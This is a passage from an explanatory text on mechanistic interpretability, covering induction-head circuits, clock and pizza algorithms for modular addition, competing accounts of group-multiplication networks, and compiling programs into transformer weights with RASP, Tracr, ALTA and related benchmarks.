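These claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference when imposed separately, but only 35% when imposed together, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads had guessed roughly this figure when the team described the experiment to them.

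The team then let the induction heads use more information:

| Information available to the induction heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 35% |
| Current and previous tokens through all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 62% |
| The same, plus the token two back for queries and keys | 76% |
| Queries and keys from the previous-token head and three other heads, left unaltered | 91% |
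| The 76% version, but with those three other heads treated in the queries as attending only to the current token | 86% |
| The same, plus a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89% |

The 91% version scores highest but explains less, since it leaves four heads unchanged and unexplained. The last two versions test more specific claims. The three other heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, wherever these occur, so treating them as attending to the current position lowers the score only slightly. The rule in the last row covers cases such as "I've", where the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". All these scores would be lower on ordinary tokens, where induction helps less.

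A hand-written version of the simple circuit might recover more than 35% in a substitution test. Causal scrubbing takes information away from weights that were trained with it, whereas someone writing new weights could adjust them to work without it. The 89% explanation identifies the tokens and heads that matter but doesn't specify which weights to write, and the researchers acknowledge that their explanations are not fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

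### Approximate matches and larger models

The token two back probably helps partly because it makes matches more precise. Suppose a text contains "X A B" and "Y A C" and then ends in "X A". The simple circuit divides its attention equally between B and C. A circuit that also compares the tokens before each A would favor B.

Trained heads can also complete patterns that match only approximately. Olsson and colleagues give examples in which a head finds a token similar to A and predicts something similar to what followed it. In translation, the similar token can be the same word in another language. Olsson and colleagues could not yet prove how heads do this in general, but they thought the known mechanism could extend naturally to approximate matches.

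The hand-written circuit shows how the matching half could work. Suppose two related tokens have vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.8, instead of separate one-hot vectors. The related token then scores 8, compared with 10 for an exact match. If it is the only match among four positions, it still gets about 0.999 of the attention. If an exact match is also present, the exact match gets about 0.88 and the related token about 0.12. For translation, the output-value matrix must also map the attended word to its counterpart in the other language.

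The evidence for the mechanism weakens as models grow. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and removed attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. For small attention-only models, they had strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of the improvement in prediction that comes from having more context. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. In one experiment, they built half of the circuit into the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they added the previous-token head's contribution directly to the attention calculation, so that an induction circuit could fit in one layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

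In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of induction heads from two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly random guessing. This shows that the heads matter for these tasks, but it doesn't show that they use the two-head circuit in its simple form.

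Larger models may also have several heads that contribute to induction. In Pythia 160M, a language model with about 160 million weights, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that some heads became stronger at induction while others became much weaker. In the 14-million-weight version, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. If other heads can perform part of the same function, a substitution test on only one head may reveal little.

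## Modular addition and group multiplication

In small arithmetic tasks, unlike with ordinary text, a tester can try every possible input. Addition modulo p gives the remainder after dividing the sum by p, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, as on a clock. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers have trained many networks on this task and have also written weights for it by hand, so it is a good task for studying whether two networks that always give the same answers must work in the same way.

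### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network memorized those pairs early and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

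The researchers then worked out an algorithm from the weights. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. Combine the points to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and add up the scores for all the frequencies in use.

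A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo p gets the highest score.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. Step 1 turns 3 into (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 into (−0.22, −0.97). Step 2 gives 0.62 for the cosine of the sum and 0.78 for the sine. The scores from step 3 are in the first row below, and the second row adds the scores for k = 2 and k = 3.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
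|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 1, scores highest, but only by 0.38. With p = 113 the lead would be about 0.0015, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding frequencies widens the lead because their waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

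The trained transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its output weights use only ten combinations of the hidden neurons, two for each frequency. Step 2 implies that these combinations should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and those formulas explain 93% to 98% of their variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explains 95% of the variance in the final scores. When Nanda and colleagues used this sum in place of the network's scores, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% was slightly harmful.

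Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%.

One of their checks comes close to a substitution test. They replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with short formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. But they fitted the formulas' coefficients to the trained neurons, so the replacements weren't fully hand-written. The formulas also describe the neurons' outputs but don't explain how ReLU neurons multiply cosines.

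### A formula for every weight

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for all the weights of a simpler network. It has one hidden layer and no attention, and its hidden neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k and three phases (shifts of the wave), and its weights are:

- From the first input, a: cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
- From the second input, b: cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
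- To each answer, c: cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

Squaring supplies the multiplication that step 2 needs, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. When expanded with trigonometric identities, each neuron's contribution to the score for c includes ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which doesn't depend on the phases φ₁ and φ₂. Every other term does, and Gromov chose the phases at random, so across many neurons those terms mostly cancel while the phase-free terms add up.

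The formula therefore becomes more accurate as the hidden layer gets wider, and it can reach 100% accuracy. Trained networks reach 100% at a smaller width because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do.

A person can also choose better phases. For example, with six neurons of the same frequency, numbered j = 0 to 5, setting φ₁ = 60°j, φ₂ = 240°j and φ₃ = 300°j makes all the unwanted terms cancel exactly. For p = 7, 18 neurons cover all three frequencies, and the right answer scores 9 while every wrong answer scores −1.5.

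The trained weights are waves, like the formula's, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ is usually close to 0, as the formula requires. The match is closer for networks trained with AdamW, a widely used training method, than for those trained with plain gradient descent. Even at the end of training, though, the trained weights are noisier than pure waves. Comparing the weights one by one isn't useful because the phases are arbitrary. But the two networks share the rule that links the three phases of each neuron, which is a fairly strong internal match for a network with a single hidden layer.

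The same weights also work with ReLU neurons if the layer is wide enough, though Gromov showed this only experimentally. The approach extends to tasks such as a² + b² modulo p. For (a + b)², the formula is right only about half the time, because square roots modulo p come in pairs and the formula uses only one root from each pair.

The same kind of network can learn multiplication modulo p, but Gromov had no formula for the weights. Logarithms provide one. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3 = 3¹ and 5 = 3⁵, so 3 × 5 = 3⁶ = 1. Multiplying these numbers therefore means adding their exponents modulo 6, which the addition formula can do. Zero has to be handled separately. This gives a network that can multiply, but only inspecting the trained weights could show whether training finds the same method.

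*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many numbers. It also reports that a network with 5,000 hidden neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 11, learned weights qualitatively similar to the formula's.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that many networks add modulo p with a different algorithm from the rotation described in the previous work. They call the rotation algorithm the clock and the other one the pizza. The pizza also starts by placing each number on a circle, but then it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

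The average of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the center of the circle. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to a midpoint, which means picking the right pair of opposite pizza slices. The line's angle is half the angle of the sum, so the network must double it. It can do this roughly with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At t = 22.5°, the two expressions are 0.54 and 0.71. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, as in InceptionV1's edge detectors, whereas the clock algorithm needs actual multiplication, which attention can do.

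The pizza's score for c is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The next table gives scores for four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, again with k = 1.

| Inputs a, b | Clock, c = 1 | Clock, c = 2 | Pizza, c = 1 | Pizza, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
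| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms choose 1 every time, but the pizza algorithm's margin shrinks when the two points are nearly opposite. On a 12-hour clock, two points can be exactly opposite, and the algorithm then fails because pairs with different sums, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, both average to the center.

So whether the two algorithms have the same output depends on what counts as output. The chosen answers agree, but the scores behind them don't. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell trained networks apart. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention was fixed so that it treated every position equally, and took two measurements:

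| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to a small change in a's vector and to the same change in b's. The responses are the same in the pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the vectors, but generally differ in the clock, where the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's score depends mostly on a − b, as it does in the pizza. Both measurements suggest that the first network uses the clock and the second uses the pizza.

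The researchers then reduced each network's number vectors to a single circle. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As the pizza formula predicts, that network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of a − b. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles with different frequencies.

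Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention was fixed and found a sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed more attention to end up with a clock. Some networks may well combine both algorithms, and many use neither, at least in a recognizable form. Among one-layer transformers that got every test answer right, only 34% had number vectors that passed a strict test for being circular. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left analyzing those networks for later.

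Hand-written clock weights solve the task and are a good account of how some trained networks solve it. For other trained networks, they show only how a network could solve it, even though the answers match on every possible input.

### Two accounts of the same group networks

Two rearrangements of five objects, done one after the other, have the same effect as a single rearrangement. The 120 rearrangements, or permutations, form the group S₅ when combined this way. The integers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p. Two research teams trained the same kind of small ReLU network to combine permutations but gave different explanations of how it does so.

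*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalized the rotation algorithm. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. For addition modulo p, the matrices can be rotations. According to the paper, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of ρ(z) for each possible answer z, and uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as z's score. The trace is largest when z is the right answer. For rotations it equals 2cos(w(x + y − z)), twice the clock's score.

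The evidence looked strong. In a network trained on S₅, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and almost all of the input weights fit the same two. Removing the main matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Replacing the neurons' values with the exact matrix entries instead lowered the loss by 70%. Similar patterns appeared in seven groups, though networks trained from different random starting weights often used different representations.

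Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this setup and noticed that the input a neuron receives from each permutation takes only a few values. The permutations that share a value form a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is all the permutations that move a given object to a given place.

Suppose one such neuron tests whether applying permutation y and then permutation x moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Let m be the place where y puts that object, and let n be the place from which x moves an object to place 1. The combined permutation makes the move exactly when m = n. Assign places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts m's number from n's and fires if the result is positive. The result is 0 when m = n, so firing rules out the move from 5 to 1. Enough neurons of this kind can identify the combined permutation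 by elimination.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and tested the idea by altering them. Flipping the sign of the input from one permutation should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Flipping both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since a neuron would then fire for negative results too, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

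They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well. Weights that are constant on cosets also look concentrated on certain representations, and the scores correlate with the traces even if the network never multiplies a matrix. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the representation that only records whether a permutation is odd or even.

### Writing down the whole network

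Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that every network they examined had both properties. Each account was right about the individual neurons, but neither gave enough detail to write the network's weights by hand. The first left the multiplication by ReLU neurons largely unexplained, and the second didn't specify which numbers the neurons should use or the output weights.

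The completed example uses 25 neurons, one for each combination of starting place and final place, all with the same five numbers. When a neuron fires, the network subtracts that neuron's value from the score of every permutation that makes the move the neuron rules out. The right permutation scores 0. For any other permutation, the differences for the five objects add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and the permutation scores −2 or lower.

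This is a special case of the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe:

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ from a small set that the matrices of ρ permute. In the example there are five of these vectors, one for each place, and a is the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The formula contains the representation from the first account and the cosets from the second. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs at least 5² = 25 neurons and the other needs 10² = 100.

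To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to build an idealized version of each trained network. They calculated the right answer's lead in score in the idealized network, then a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 8, the real network must also be right. Repeating this for all inputs gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running the real network on every input gives its exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

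They applied this test to 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% averages two very different groups. For 45 of the networks the guarantee was at least 95%, and for about half it was 0%. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee depart from the formula. In terms of the example, some use different lists of numbers in different neurons, and others lack some of the 25 combinations. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks.

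Earlier experiments had not settled the dispute because they were too easy to pass. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction. The guarantee is harder to get because it depends on every weight, but a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account does describe something real about the neurons, and the researchers may have been too pessimistic in filling in the details it leaves open.

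The idealized networks are a hybrid of hand-written and trained weights. A formula gives the weights their form, but labels read off the trained network determine which version of the formula to use.

### Can several explanations be correct?

Better measurements distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and the two accounts of group multiplication networks turned out to be parts of a single account. Neither outcome is guaranteed in general. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of perfect explanations of one small XOR network. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed on. The explanations of the XOR network were not identifiable. They also conflicted, because they described the same behavior at the same level of detail but assigned different computations to the network.

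Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation only has to predict what the network does or help people control it, so having several does no harm. The clock formula is fine for a pizza network if you only want the network's answers. But it will mislead you about which pairs the network is likely to get wrong after some damage, so the choice of explanation still matters for more demanding predictions. Other replies are to adopt stricter criteria or to require that an explanation pass several different kinds of test.

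Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of such tests. They treat an explanation as a series of steps that match successive parts of the network, with a way to translate between the network's vectors and the explanation's simpler values. They then require four things:

- **Cumulative match:** running the explanation from the start gives the same intermediate values as the network.
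- **Single-step match:** each step, starting from the network's own values, gives the right next values.
- **Cumulative replacement:** replacing everything up to a given step leaves the network's output unchanged.
- **Single-step replacement:** replacing one step alone leaves the output unchanged.

The first two are versions of internal match and the last two are substitution tests. Each has an error rate, the share of inputs on which it fails. The cumulative versions matter because small errors can build up. If each of three steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole series fails on at most 3%, but with 100 steps that upper limit is 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

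Palumbo and colleagues pointed out that earlier evidence for the rotation algorithm covered only individual steps, so they ran all four tests on that network. The explanation passed with no mismatches, which puts the error rate below about 0.03%. But this result depends on a lenient definition of a match for the middle step, which counts two sets of values as equal if they have the same effect on everything that follows. When the researchers instead compared the values after rounding them to one decimal place, the error rate for that step was 100%, so the algorithm predicts the network's intermediate values only roughly.

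In a second case, the explanation that better matched the network's internal values was worse at predicting its output. The researchers trained a transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. The network appears to try the possible assignments of true and false, with 34 neurons each responding to some of them. A simple description of these neurons got the intermediate values wrong for about 31% of formulas, and a more complicated one for about 18%. But the simple description got the final answer wrong for only 0.3% of formulas, and the complicated one for 1.3%.

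For modular addition, Wu and colleagues cite Yip and others (2024), who found that a layer of ReLU neurons can act as a numerical integral, which approximates a smooth curve by adding up many small pieces. This helps explain how ReLU neurons compute the products that the original account only measured. Wu and colleagues also cite Morwani and others (2024), who proved that in networks that square their inputs, the solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin must have the features that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

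*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for the whole task. This need not conflict with the difference between clocks and pizzas, because both add up a few waves that peak at the right answer and so are the same algorithm at that level of description. Anyone writing the weights still has to choose between them, because the clock requires a multiplication and the pizza requires an absolute value.

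## Compiling programs into transformer weights

Someone had to work out the weights separately for each of the circuits described so far. A compiler automates this by translating a human-readable program into transformer weights. The programmer still has to find the algorithm, but doesn't have to choose the weights.

### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (numbered from 0), and builds new sequences of the same length from them. It has four main kinds of operation:

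| Operation | What it does | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | Tripling the positions of "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | MLP layer (a layer of ordinary neurons) |
| Select | Compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition | Mark positions in "hello" that have the same letter | Where an attention head attends |
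| Aggregate | Averages the values at the marked positions | With the first two positions marked, 10, 20, 30 gives 15 | What the head copies |
| Selector width | Counts the marked positions | Counting equal letters in "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | One or two heads, then an MLP layer |

RASP leaves out anything a standard transformer can't do. For example, a program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program for a task therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads the task requires.

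Weiss and colleagues quoted Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" when they described a RASP program for simple logical inference. Their software worked out the network's layers and attention heads but not its weights, so it did not create the network itself.

### From three lines of code to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does produce the weights. Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens up to and including each position are "x":

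```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations. Here `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions, and `is_x` depends on the tokens.
2. It lists the values each variable could take, given a fixed vocabulary and maximum length. For up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
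3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. The MLP blocks are lookup tables for categories and approximations for numbers.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this and sometimes adds more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and reserves them throughout the network. A category gets one dimension per possible value, and a number gets a single dimension.
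6. It combines the blocks in each layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model for this program has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the inputs, including the token, the position and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP layer sets `is_x` to 1 wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer has one head, which scores a position 100 if the program selects it and 0 if not, and copies `is_x` from the selected positions into `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers.

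For the input "x a c x", the model computes:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Every input also begins with a special start token. For ordinary selections, this token gets an attention score of 50, so the head attends to it only if the program has selected nothing. The column of −10s in the hand-written induction head solved the same problem.

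The start token also makes counting possible. An attention head can only average, so it can't directly output the number of positions it attends to. Tracr makes the head attend equally to the start token and the w selected positions, copying 1 from the start token and 0 from the others. The head then outputs 1/(1 + w), which an MLP layer converts to w. For the letter "l" in "hello", w is 2, so the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP layer computes 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. Large counts are harder to tell apart, since 1/101 is very close to 1/102. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that the weights for this operation have to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

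Some operations that are easy to write in RASP have no simple equivalent in weights. Suppose a head should attend to positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the positions with a 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, no single head can compute "or" when the two conditions use separate variables. The programmer can avoid this problem by first combining the variables into pairs, but the pairs take up many more dimensions.

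### Compressing a compiled model

Trained networks don't reserve separate dimensions for every variable. To make a compiled model more like them, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix that compresses its residual stream into fewer dimensions. Every layer reads and writes through this matrix, and all the other weights keep their compiled values. Training penalized wrong outputs and any difference between the layers' outputs and those of the same layers in the uncompressed model.

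The model that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. The researchers could see what the matrix had kept, because they knew what every original dimension meant. With eight dimensions, the matrix mostly gave separate dimensions to the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart. It stored the positions in overlapping directions, a case of superposition.

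A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's position, starting from 0. For 5, 2, 9, the counts are 1, 0 and 2, so the sorted list is 2, 5, 9. The compressed version of the compiled model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The difference came from how the models store the target position. The compiled model stores it as a category, with one dimension per position, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

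The compressed model's internal values differed from the compiled model's, even though the outputs matched and training had explicitly rewarded an internal match. The compressed model may well still count and then move, and so follow the same program at the level of RASP, but the compiler's labels no longer describe its values correctly. Lindner and colleagues considered this a setback for making compiled models realistic, but also an opportunity to study which encodings networks tend to learn.

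### Compiled models as answer keys

Researchers usually have no independent way to check a proposed explanation of a trained network. For a compiled transformer, the correct explanation is the program it was compiled from. Researchers can therefore test an interpretability method by applying it to the weights alone and comparing what it finds with the program.

One model isn't enough for this, and RASP programs are slow to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, therefore assembled 121 programs with their compiled weights. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million weights. Language models wrote some of the programs and people wrote the rest. Each generated program had to pass five checks:

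1. It runs without errors.
2. It agrees with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 test inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator.
4. It compiles into weights.
5. The resulting transformer also gives the right answers on the 1,000 inputs.

The fifth check is necessary because a correct program can still produce faulty weights. On 101 of the tasks, with five attempts at each, GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote a correct RASP program for 57, mostly those with short programs. When it could use Python, it solved 96%.

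Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, which is the main objection to using them. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own labeled dimensions. A method could do well on them by exploiting this tidiness and then fail on a trained network. Thurnherr and Scheurer accept this and recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on compiled models would count against it. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might rely on properties that only trained networks have. They describe evaluations on compiled models as a "minimum bar".

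### A known circuit in trained weights

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) responded to the objection in *InterpBench* by training new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. In 85 of their 86 models, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other model uses a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

The method first assigns each part of the program to an attention head or MLP layer of the new transformer. Training then uses interchange interventions, which, like causal scrubbing, replace some of a model's internal values with those from another input. For example, if the program that counts "x" tokens runs on "x a c x", but `is_x` is replaced with its values for "a a a a", the program outputs 0 everywhere, although the input still contains two "x" tokens. Training pushes the transformer to give the same wrong answer when the corresponding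 layer's values are replaced in the same way.

The rest of the transformer could still influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the parts outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. With this penalty, replacing any one of those parts changed the output in at most 9% of cases in the 16 models they studied most closely, and usually in none. Some of the parts had large effects when the penalty was left out.

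The weights of InterpBench models look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than compiled weights do. For the "x"-counting task, the researchers compared the distributions of weights using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Against an ordinary trained model, the compiled model scored 6.87 and the InterpBench model scored 0.16. InterpBench models also behaved more like ordinary ones when the researchers removed the parts that an automatic method had marked as unimportant. Across five tasks, their correlation with ordinary models was 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

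The known circuits describe the more realistic models less exactly. Some parts outside the circuit had substantial effects when the researchers set their values to zero, a cruder intervention than the one used in training. When they replaced everything outside the circuit in the "x"-counting model with average values all at once, none of the model's answers were within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and 84% were within 0.25. The researchers note that changing so many values together can disrupt any network, but they also say the circuits may not be entirely accurate.

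Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to select the important parts. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. A version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients (how the output responds to small changes), did about as well as ACDC, while the basic version did poorly. This ranking may partly reflect how the models were trained, because the training left very small gradients, which probably put some of the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each model also performs only one small task, so the ranking might not hold for large language models.

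### Loops and larger programs

Tracr's lookup tables become impractical when a step depends on many variables. Recognizing whether ten letters spell a word would take a table with 26¹⁰ rows, about 140 trillion. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presented a language and compiler that uses a list of rules instead, with one hidden neuron per rule. It can recognize a vocabulary of 1,000 ten-letter words with 1,000 rules.

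ALTA also allows loops. It gives every layer the same weights, so passing through another layer amounts to repeating the same step, and the network can stop when a variable reaches a certain value. One of its programs finds whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a property called parity. Each position starts with its own digit and a flag that shows whether it has finished. Only the first position starts as finished. In each layer, any unfinished position whose left neighbor has finished combines the neighbor's value with its own using XOR, then sets its flag. For the input 1, 0, 1:

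| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (finished) | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 (finished) | 1 (finished) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 (finished) | 1 (finished) | 0 (finished) |

The last value is 0 because the sequence contains an even number of 1s. The same weights work for any length if the network can repeat the layer enough times.

Shaw and colleagues also wrote an addition program that needs N + 2 layers for numbers of up to N digits. The compiled model correctly added every pair they sampled of numbers with 1 to 50 digits. Another program solves SCAN, a test in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables can take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons in its MLP layers. However, it needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples.

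### Running programs inside a transformer

One can compile an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, instead of compiling each program separately. Christos Tzamos and others at the company Percepta did this in March 2026. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps. According to *Loom* (2026), the transformer has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 numbers and attention heads that use only two dimensions each. It takes the program as input tokens and writes out a growing record of the computation.

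At each step the transformer has to find earlier values in this record, and comparing the current position with millions of earlier ones would be slow. The solution, as @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, explains, is to place the memory addresses on a parabola. Give address j the key (2j, −j²), and let a head that wants address t use the query (t, 1). The score is then

2tj − j² = t² − (t − j)²

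which is highest when j = t. For t = 3, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Because the keys lie on a curve, a search can repeatedly discard large groups of addresses without calculating all their scores. Finding one address among a million takes on the order of 20 steps.

*Loom* presents a different design, which keeps the program and its data in fixed-size memory. Another compiler, described in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), turns Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, into transformers. Its makers tested it by generating random Turing machines and checking the tokens that the resulting transformers produced.

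Compiling into an existing language model is harder because, unlike Tracr's models, it uses normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. A stored 7 might reach the next layer as 0.7 or as 70. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, handled this by storing a reference value alongside each number. If normalization turns a reference of 1 and a value of 7 into 0.1 and 0.7, their ratio is still 7. Sah worked out weights that recover this ratio even when the scale varies by a factor of more than 250. The compiled circuits use new dimensions in the residual stream, which leaves the existing ones free for language.

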